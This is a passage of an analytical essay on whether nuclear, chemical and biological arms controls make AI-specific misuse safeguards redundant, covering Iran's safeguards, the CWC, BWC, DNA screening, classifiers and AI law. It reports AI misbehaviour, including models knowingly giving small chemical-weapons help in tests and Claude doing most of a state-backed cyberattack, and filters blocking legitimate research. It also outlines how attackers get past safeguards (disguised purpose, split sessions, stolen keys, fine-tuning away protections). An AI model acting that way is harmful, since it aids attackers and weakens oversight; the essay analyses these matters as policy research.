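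Models have become more reliable since then, though unevenly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates somewhat less than the company's earlier models. Sonnet 5.5 answered more factual questions correctly than Sonnet 5, but also gave slightly more wrong answers, because it declined fewer questions. Hallucination alone is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss the danger than it was in 2025.

The claim that expertise is needed has held up better. Non-experts missed errors made by Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available a year after Bajema and Zarka described this problem. If users grow used to trusting the answers because models make fewer mistakes, the remaining mistakes may become harder to catch.

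They also stressed that AI needs relevant data, which in weapons work is often secret or doesn't exist. This point remains strong for nuclear weapon designs and for how an agent behaves after its release. It is weaker for ordinary laboratory science, where the general-purpose models in Zhang's trial helped novices a great deal without any special data. Of those novices, 89.6 per cent also said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

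The claim that AI cannot teach practical skill now looks too strong. In the laboratory trial, people who attended regularly did significantly better at growing cells if they had AI, although the difference among all participants fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague. But more than half of those without AI also succeeded, so the researchers may have overestimated how much tacit knowledge the task takes.

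That trial is itself out of date, although the physical obstacles have changed much less than the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Participants had the strongest models of summer 2025, some of which arrived only in the trial's last weeks. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

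### Plotters who asked a chatbot

Actual plots are the most realistic evidence, but police and court records seldom show what AI added. The two clearest American cases both involved explosives.

A serving special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. A search engine could probably have answered all the questions the police listed, and a soldier with his training may have needed little help.

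In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the federal complaint against his alleged accomplice, records from an AI chat program showed that the bomber had used it to research powerful explosions. The complaint also alleges that the accomplice sent him large amounts of a chemical used in explosives. The complaint does not show whether he learned anything from the program that he then used, or whether he could have built the bomb without it.

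Neither man was trying to make a chemical or nuclear weapon. The cases show that attackers will ask a chatbot for help, but not that AI gave either man an ability he lacked.

Such records probably miss some cases, because investigators may not look for AI conversations. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer also leaves no record with an AI company, so the police could find the conversation only on that computer, if the user had kept it.

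## How well do the controls work today, and which harms do they not reach?

Nobody has measured AI's uplift to would-be attackers well enough to dismiss it. Concerns about AI misuse are therefore redundant only if existing controls work now and cover most of the serious harms. IAEA safeguards are the most developed of these controls, but they have largely broken down in Iran, the only country without nuclear weapons to have stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

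### Iran's unverified uranium

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

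According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the agency and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board adopted another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the intense fighting lasted until April.

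The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the first attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The 440.9 kg contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent.

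The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a state could turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks. By November 2026, its inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for seventeen months. They also didn't know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

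Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In the months before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued its June report, the agency had access only to the three units listed at Bushehr, a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel. It had no access to ten other facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has not been inside the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021.

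Iran has never told International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors exactly where one of its four declared enrichment plants, at Isfahan, is located, and they cancelled their planned visit when the attacks began. The agency can still buy satellite images. Early in 2026, these showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to look inside, but Iran refused, and satellite images can't show what the vehicles are carrying.

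Iran says it is refusing because normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. In November the US State Department was also offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. A government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to show anyone where its uranium is. But four Western governments say in a joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the IAEA has found no technical or safety reason that prevents it from visiting the damaged sites.

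Those four governments proposed the resolution by which the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in breach. The referral, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes as the first of Iran in twenty years, completed the IAEA's formal response but did not reopen the sites to inspectors. On 19 November, the same countries again pressed Iran at a Board meeting and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

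AI did not cause this breakdown, since Iran shut inspectors out openly, and making chatbots refuse to discuss uranium would not restore inspections. But the breakdown does affect the argument about AI, because Iran may already have the fissile material it needs. For most would-be bomb makers, getting that material is the obstacle that technical advice cannot remove. If Iran still has the uranium, much of the remaining work is engineering, which a capable model could help with. The help might be small because Iran has an experienced nuclear workforce, although Israel killed several of its leading scientists in 2025.

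The case is also a partial success for safeguards. Inspectors knew the size of the stockpile to within a few kilograms, and when they lost track of it, the world learned quickly.

### Another review conference without agreement

NPT members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed text, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three consecutive conferences had never failed before, though he thinks delegates came remarkably close to agreement this time.

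States at the 2026 NPT Review Conference disagreed mainly about Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, which apparently prevented agreement on an otherwise modest document. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) suggests that the deadlock came more from several disputes among a handful of countries than from a single dispute between two.

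Negotiators had already cut much of the text in search of a compromise. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last draft no longer mentioned Iran's non-compliance. It said only that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons, and even that sentence was still in dispute. Negotiators had also removed expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to their last arms control treaty, which expired in February.

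The conference's deadlock does not release any country from the treaty, and inspections elsewhere continue. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also blocked the two previous conferences, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. On that view, the deadlock is only weak evidence that members have lost interest in non-proliferation.

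The review conference's failure to reach consensus is evidence of how hard the controls are to update. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists AI, along with attacks on nuclear facilities, among the threats that formed the background to the meeting. If AI makes secret nuclear work easier, inspectors may need wider powers, and governments would have to agree to give them. The last large increase in their powers, the Additional Protocol, dates from 1997 and is still voluntary.

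The controls have worked much better over the long term than they have recently. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and then let the IAEA check its account. The controls are only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, but inspections make it easier for a government not to build one, because they give it some assurance that its neighbours aren't building one either.

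### Chemical weapons after the declared stockpiles

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The NPT has no comparable achievement. But this total covers only what members declared. It excludes any stockpiles in Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan, which are not members, and anything a member leaves out of its declaration.

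Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff soon found gaps in its account, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, almost three years after the last of the declared chemicals had left the country.

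The government responsible fell in December 2024, and its successors have let inspectors in. In early 2026, the OPCW still had more than 100 possible undeclared sites to examine. The new government's cooperation is encouraging, but that is a large number for a country that inspectors had watched for over a decade. Some evidence is also already gone, including cylinders that vanished from a site near Aleppo.

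The controls have not prevented the open use of chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. The OPCW reported in November 2024, and again in February 2025, that samples from the front line contained CS, a tear gas. The Convention allows police to use CS against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW was not asked to establish who had used it. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies the charge. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but the OPCW's findings do not confirm this.

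Neither Syria nor whoever used the gas in Ukraine needed AI. Governments already have chemists and armies. These cases weaken the assumption that a ban and inspectors will stop a government that has decided to use chemical weapons.

Security at ordinary chemical plants matters more for stopping terrorists and criminals. From 2007, the United States ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme, which covered roughly 3,200 sites with chemicals that someone might steal or release. The government approved each site's security plan, sent inspectors, and checked the names of people with access against its list of suspected terrorists.

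Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate. More than two years later, Congress had still not restored it. The responsible agency can advise companies that want help, but it cannot inspect a plant without the owner's consent or require anyone to submit employees' names. Many companies have presumably kept their fences and guards, but federal inspectors no longer check this under the programme, and it no longer requires new plants to install them.

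This lapse is a bigger problem for the redundancy claim than anything in Syria. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting dangerous materials will also work against attackers who use AI. But the main federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals against terrorists has no legal force in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

### Should governments repair the controls instead?

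A defender of the older controls can answer that their failures are a reason to repair them. Iran needs a diplomatic agreement, Syria needs inspectors with time and money, and the American programme needs a short act of Congress. None of these requires a rule about AI. Repaired controls would also stop attackers who never use AI and those who use an open-weight model that no company monitors.

A government that worried about chatbots but left its chemical plants unsecured would have its priorities wrong. AI could also help fix some gaps in the controls. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), staff are looking into using AI to check members' draft laws against the basic requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could help the dozens of countries whose laws are missing or incomplete.

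But this is the wrong-remedy position, and anyone who holds it accepts that the controls are inadequate today and takes for granted that they will be repaired. Congress failed to extend a programme that most of its members supported, though no technical obstacle prevented it. American regulators knew for well over a decade that a buyer could get radioactive sources with a doctored licence, and still dropped a rule meant to prevent it.

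While a control is down, other measures that stop attackers become more valuable. In a made-up example, 100 people plan to steal chemicals for an attack, and plant security stops 90 of them. A second measure that stops half of the remaining 10 prevents five attacks. Without plant security, the same measure would prevent 50. This example assumes that the two measures work independently, and it leaves out the cost of the second. Evidence that controls are failing can therefore also support adding other measures, not only repairing the controls.

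The reply also has less force where there are no controls to repair. Iran and American chemical plants had working controls until recently, but governments never built an equivalent system for biological weapons.

### Why biology is the largest exception

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Like the chemical treaty, it defines these weapons by purpose, so it covers organisms that nobody has yet made. But it has no inspection body, which the chemical treaty does have. A small support unit in Geneva helps members hold meetings and exchange reports, but many members do not submit the yearly reports they promised.

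The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In the 1990s, members negotiated a system of declarations and visits to prevent a repeat. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose company secrets, and the talks collapsed. Members set up a working group in 2022 to reconsider such measures.

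A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where five governments hold vetoes. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. The Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation.

Even a well-funded inspectorate would find biological agents harder to monitor than nuclear material. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium does not multiply, whereas microbes reproduce, so a tiny sample can become a large stock and inspectors learn little from measuring how much a lab holds. Viruses have no equivalent of the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines and beer.

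The Australia Group's export lists cover pathogens and certain laboratory equipment, Resolution 1540 applies to biological weapons, and several countries license the laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms. These rules mostly secure known organisms in known places.

Companies that make DNA to order are another possible checkpoint. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule. Careful companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This is similar to a chemical supplier checking an order against a list of precursors, but it has less legal backing. Screening is voluntary in most countries, and not every company does it. In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or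 replace it.

In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins had escaped screening software, and that a patch improved detection. Defenders can therefore respond to such weaknesses if someone finds them before attackers do and the companies using the software install the patch.

Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties. That gives OPCW inspectors a small role in biology, but the chemical schedules list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. At the OPCW's Shanghai workshop, participants from 28 countries heard that AI tools for drug discovery could also help people design proteins and toxins, and that this had increased concern about misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors. A newly designed toxin, like a newly designed nerve agent, would be illegal as a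 weapon but would not be on the schedules.

A contagious disease can also spread to countries the attacker never visited, whereas a nerve agent injures only the people exposed to it. This is why so many writers on AI and weapons, including those who doubt the danger, focus mostly on biology.

A gap in the controls does not by itself show that AI will help anyone exploit it. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues got no clear benefit from AI, and biological work is difficult in practice even where no controls apply. But these difficulties are matters of skill, which better AI might reduce. If it does, biology has no equivalent of guarded plutonium stores to fall back on.

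### Cyberattack has no material at all

Breaking into a computer network takes a computer, a connection and knowledge of the target's weaknesses. A government could restrict only information and software at source. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among some forty countries, has covered certain intrusion software since 2013, with exceptions that let researchers report flaws. Criminal law applies too, but attackers often work from countries that will not arrest them.

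AI's contribution is also easier to see in cyberattacks than in weapons work, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Bengio and colleagues (2026) find that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are using general-purpose AI, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

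Most cyberattacks steal money or data and kill nobody. The more worrying ones could target hospitals, power grids or factories. The OPCW workshop record mentions attacks on the operation of chemical facilities, which might release a toxic gas without anyone making, buying or carrying a chemical weapon. Neither export lists nor the Convention's inspections would reveal preparations for such an attack. The lapsed American programme did require high-risk plants to protect their computer systems.

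### Which of the worst harms are covered?

| Harm | Is there a scarce material to guard? | Do international inspectors check? | What weakens the control now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes, but each state guards its own stocks | Nobody outside Iran can verify about ten significant quantities |
| Another state builds a nuclear bomb | Yes, but a state can make it | Yes | A government can shut inspectors out |
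| Chemical attack | Often not | Yes, mainly for listed chemicals and larger plants | Undeclared sites, and no mandatory US programme for high-risk plants |
| Dirty bomb | Partly | No | Weak checks on buyers of some sources |
| Biological attack | No | No | Voluntary and incomplete screening of DNA orders |
| Cyberattack | No | No | Controls start mostly at the target |

The harms differ so much in size that counting rows would be misleading. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill a hundred thousand people or more, and a severe epidemic could kill millions. Chemical terrorism and dirty bombs are much smaller in scale.

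Of the harms that could kill the most people, existing controls cover nuclear terrorism well, and they cover the spread of nuclear weapons to new states as long as governments let inspectors work. They leave most of the biological danger uncovered. Because there is no strong control on biological weapons, any argument that AI adds little to that danger would have to rest on evidence about what AI can do.

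## What do measures aimed at AI itself add, and what do they cost?

Guards, inspectors and customs officers usually encounter attackers who are already trying to steal, build or buy something. An AI developer may encounter them earlier, while they are still planning. Model-level measures, the steps a developer takes to restrict a model or access to it, are useful if they stop or expose people the older controls would miss.

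| Measure | The step it acts on | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Getting technical help | Disguise the purpose of the request |
| User checks | Getting access to a less restricted model | Misuse an approved account |
| Monitoring and reporting | Planning without being noticed | Use a model that nobody monitors |
| Withheld weights | Getting a copy to run unsupervised | Steal the weights, or download another developer's model |

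### How the measures work in practice

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get round this training. Anthropic therefore also runs its stronger models with classifiers that check questions and answers and block dangerous material in real time. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many questions. On average, more than 100 outside hackers a month have looked for one since May 2025. They test the classifiers with eight questions about biology, so their results are weaker evidence of how well the classifiers handle chemistry.

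AI models' refusals sometimes fail. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where the models operated a computer.

Vetting users lets a developer give trusted scientists answers that it withholds from the public. Anthropic vets these customers by hand. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other people have them. Claude also runs without these filters on classified US government networks, whose users already have security clearances.

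These checks work only if the approved person is the one using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key that was exempt from the weapons filters would be more dangerous. Anthropic pays specialist firms to look for leaked keys on criminal markets.

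Monitoring may add the most to the older controls, because users often tell a model things that suppliers and customs officers never hear. Anthropic describes a man who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European-made goods, and to write emails that hid who would receive them. His briefings described the plan as a way around European trade controls, but a supplier would have seen only an ordinary price request.

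Anthropic banned the account. The case did not involve nuclear or chemical weapons, but the export lists for those weapons depend on the same kind of licensing. The case supports both sides of the argument, because AI helped someone evade an export control and the AI developer saw evidence that export officials could easily have missed. Anthropic says such buying is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary on its own.

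Another group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The filters blocked many of its requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and companies, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

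The developer's own investigators chose these cases as the most notable. The cases show that monitoring can find serious weapons work, but not what share of it goes unnoticed.

### A filter for nuclear questions

Anthropic built its filter for nuclear weapons questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began testing Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment.

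Anthropic needed the government's help to judge which nuclear details were dangerous. American law keeps much weapon design information secret, so the company's staff might not recognise a dangerous answer, and officials could not freely explain what was wrong with it.

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and the team used it to build a classifier.

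Testing the classifier also raised a privacy problem, because Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. Instead, it used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

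In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the conversations correctly. Since every mistake was a missed harmful conversation, the share of harmful conversations in the test must have been:

(100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The test is therefore too small to show that false alarms are rare among real users, who hardly ever ask about building a bomb.

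Suppose that users have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would flag 10,000 of the harmless conversations and about 95 of the dangerous ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, about half of its warnings would be false.

Anthropic later began using the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second AI system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team who didn't know it was running. Catching them is better evidence than the artificial test, although the testers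 asked deliberately suspicious questions, whereas a careful attacker would try to sound innocent.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model trained without access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them, so the classifier protects nothing. This is a strong argument against the idea that Claude might leak a secret bomb design. But the young physicists in the Livermore experiment produced their design from public sources, so a model could help someone without containing any secrets. The better reason to doubt the classifier's value is that a would-be bomb maker who gets past it still has no fissile material.

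The partnership also proved fragile. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, but updating the warning signs would be much harder without people who know the secrets.

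### Do developers think nuclear controls are enough?

Leading AI developers now give nuclear weapons less attention than biological and chemical ones. As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers only chemical and biological weapons "for the time being". Anthropic explains that knowledge can speed up work on these weapons much more than work on nuclear and radiological ones, which are limited by access to materials.

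OpenAI made a similar distinction in its April 2025 framework. It listed biological and chemical weapons as one of the main risks it tracks, and required safeguards once a model becomes capable enough. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list of subjects that need more research but did not meet its criteria for tracking.

The redundancy claim has therefore already influenced what developers do, though neither company completely ignores nuclear weapons. Anthropic built the classifier and, according to the same report, still works with the Energy Department on nuclear risks.

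Their reasoning is sound for the risk that an AI model teaches terrorists to design a bomb. It doesn't cover a thief who uses AI to plan a raid on a plutonium store, or a state that uses AI to improve an enrichment plant. It is also weak for dirty bombs, since American controls on radioactive sources have repeatedly failed in tests. A developer could still reasonably give dirty bombs low priority because they would kill far fewer people than an epidemic.

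Anthropic applies a milder version of the argument to chemical weapons. It gives priority to diseases that could cause a pandemic, and expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities a chance to stop them. An attack on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's would not be catastrophic in this sense, but it would still kill people.

### Models that nobody supervises

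Refusals, user checks and monitoring all depend on people reaching the model through its developer, but users can run open-weight models themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also cheaply remove such a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. Users may even weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for an innocent purpose.

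A licence that forbids misuse does little to prevent it. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. They also note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Pan and Cheng (2025) conclude that detecting misuse "has gone out the window" in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in the magazine *Arms Control Today*. They wrote it soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that people could run on their own hardware. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no mandate to monitor AI models, even if terrorists could use them to pursue a weapon.

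They go too far in treating monitoring as no longer useful. Strong open-weight models were widely available in 2026, yet the people in Anthropic's cases still used Claude and made an effort to get around its restrictions. One Chinese actor, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, used Claude alongside a model run on an internal network. Presumably these people thought Claude was better for at least some of the work. But Anthropic could not have caught anyone who relied entirely on a downloaded model, so its cases do not show how many attackers prefer to work that way.

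Running a model privately is also easier for some people than for others. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, which most individuals would have to rent. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but can do less. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

The value of withholding a model's weights depends partly on how soon an open-weight model catches up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Its 2026 estimate is about four months. Both estimates compare general ability, and the gap in chemistry or laboratory work could differ.

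Four months is long enough to fix some weaknesses, such as a known flaw in software that screens DNA orders. It is far too short to put most physical controls in place, as the long delay over checks on buyers of radioactive sources suggests. A developer that withholds a model's weights therefore gives governments a short warning of what will soon be widely available, which helps only if they act on it.

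### Could governments control chips as they control uranium?

If a developer can't control a model after release, governments could try to control the means of making one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They think advanced chips are the equivalent of fissile material that Afina and Lewis say AI lacks, because chips are physical, few companies can make them, and a model's ability depends heavily on the amount of computing used to create it.

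Under this plan, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any intended transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, using cameras that reveal tampering to help. They would also confirm that owners had really scrapped old chips.

Unlike uranium, chips could themselves help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location from the travel time of signals between it and known points, accurately enough to show which country it is in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could shut down its main functions if someone moved it to a forbidden place.

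They also want governments and companies to guard model weights the way states guard other sensitive information about weapons. They want AI companies to detect and prevent malicious use, much as careful DNA suppliers refuse orders for dangerous organisms.

The comparison with uranium has two main weaknesses. First, highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, but the same advanced chips can serve a hospital, a bank or a weapons programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI spans almost every part of the economy. Second, an inspector can confirm that the chips are where their owner declared them without learning whether somebody is using them to plan an attack.

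The other weakness is that people can copy a model. Unlike a theft of plutonium, the theft of a model's weights wouldn't show up in an inventory, because the original stays in place. The thief can also make many more copies.

Training a new model also takes much more computing power than running a finished one. Chip controls could therefore keep a small group from building an advanced model, but they would do much less to stop it from running one that someone else had published. This makes the plan more useful against a state or company trying to train new models outside the rules than against a terrorist with a downloaded model. Its protection against terrorists depends largely on developers not releasing dangerous weights.

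### What does the law require?

Criminal law already punishes people who use AI to build a nuclear or chemical weapon, but it is less suited to a developer whose model helps a stranger build one. The American law against teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, for example, applies only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows of one, and a company that sells general access to a model normally does neither. Newer AI laws put duties on the developer before anyone is hurt.

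| | Who has the duty | What it requires on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Anyone who takes part knowingly | Not to make, or knowingly help to make, a prohibited weapon |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents |
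| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Similar to California, with faster reporting of most incidents |

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safe model. Its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. These duties also apply to open-weight models, but according to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because such models are hard to monitor afterwards.

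California relies mainly on disclosure. Its law covers the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers must explain how they handle such risks. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

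The California law does not count information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so in effect it treats AI as a danger only when AI adds something. Much public material on bomb design would probably be exempt, but a model's help in getting somebody past a mistake might not be.

None of these laws makes it a crime for a model to answer a particular question. Under California's law, a developer can publish a weak plan and follow it. The strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small. But the laws give officials information about models and incidents that they would usually get through criminal law only after an attack or an arrest.

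Pan and Cheng think Resolution 1540 already requires governments to go further, and want governments to affirm that it covers the risk of AI helping terrorists get these weapons.

### What the measures cost

Filters block some legitimate work because the same chemistry or biology can be used to make a medicine or a weapon. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic shut down research that could have led to a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen, and could not tell whether the purpose was harmful. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five such cases and says the company banned accounts. In one, according to WDBO, Claude's filters blocked help with a research grant application.

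Those examples concern biology, but a chemist who studies pesticides or nerve agent antidotes could have similar trouble. The exemptions for up to 10,000 people at one company suggest that the filters obstruct much ordinary research. A student or small laboratory may find it harder than a large firm to negotiate access. If refusals drive such users to open-weight models, the developer also can no longer see what they do.

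Safety work also takes money and expert time, which affects how much developers learn. Anthropic gives its best models stronger protections based on cheaper automated tests, and reserves its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models, to decide whether they need the same protections. This is cautious, but it means the company may know least about how much its most capable models actually help a person. Requiring such trials for every new model would produce better evidence, but small developers might not be able to pay for them.

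A third drawback is false assurance. A government that hears of a 96 per cent accurate nuclear filter might feel less need to spend money on guarding uranium, which the filter does not protect. Developers have an interest in presenting their safeguards as effective, and outsiders can check few of their claims. But developers sometimes report their own failures, as Anthropic did with the tests in which its models helped towards chemical weapons.

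### Would the same effort do more elsewhere?

People who think AI rules are the wrong remedy would instead put the effort into securing precursors, laboratories and stores of nuclear material. Better security there also stops attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all, and it doesn't require anyone to read private conversations or guess a user's purpose.

The earlier example of 100 groups shows what the comparison depends on. The groups had an expected 0.05 successes before AI, and 0.5 once AI had given all of them the necessary knowledge. Suppose filters keep this knowledge from nine in ten of the groups that lack it and use a supervised model, while groups with an unsupervised model get it freely. Alternatively, suppose governments make the material twice as hard to get. The table gives the expected successes. All the numbers are invented.

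| Share of groups using an unsupervised model | Filters only | Better material security only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Nine in ten | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

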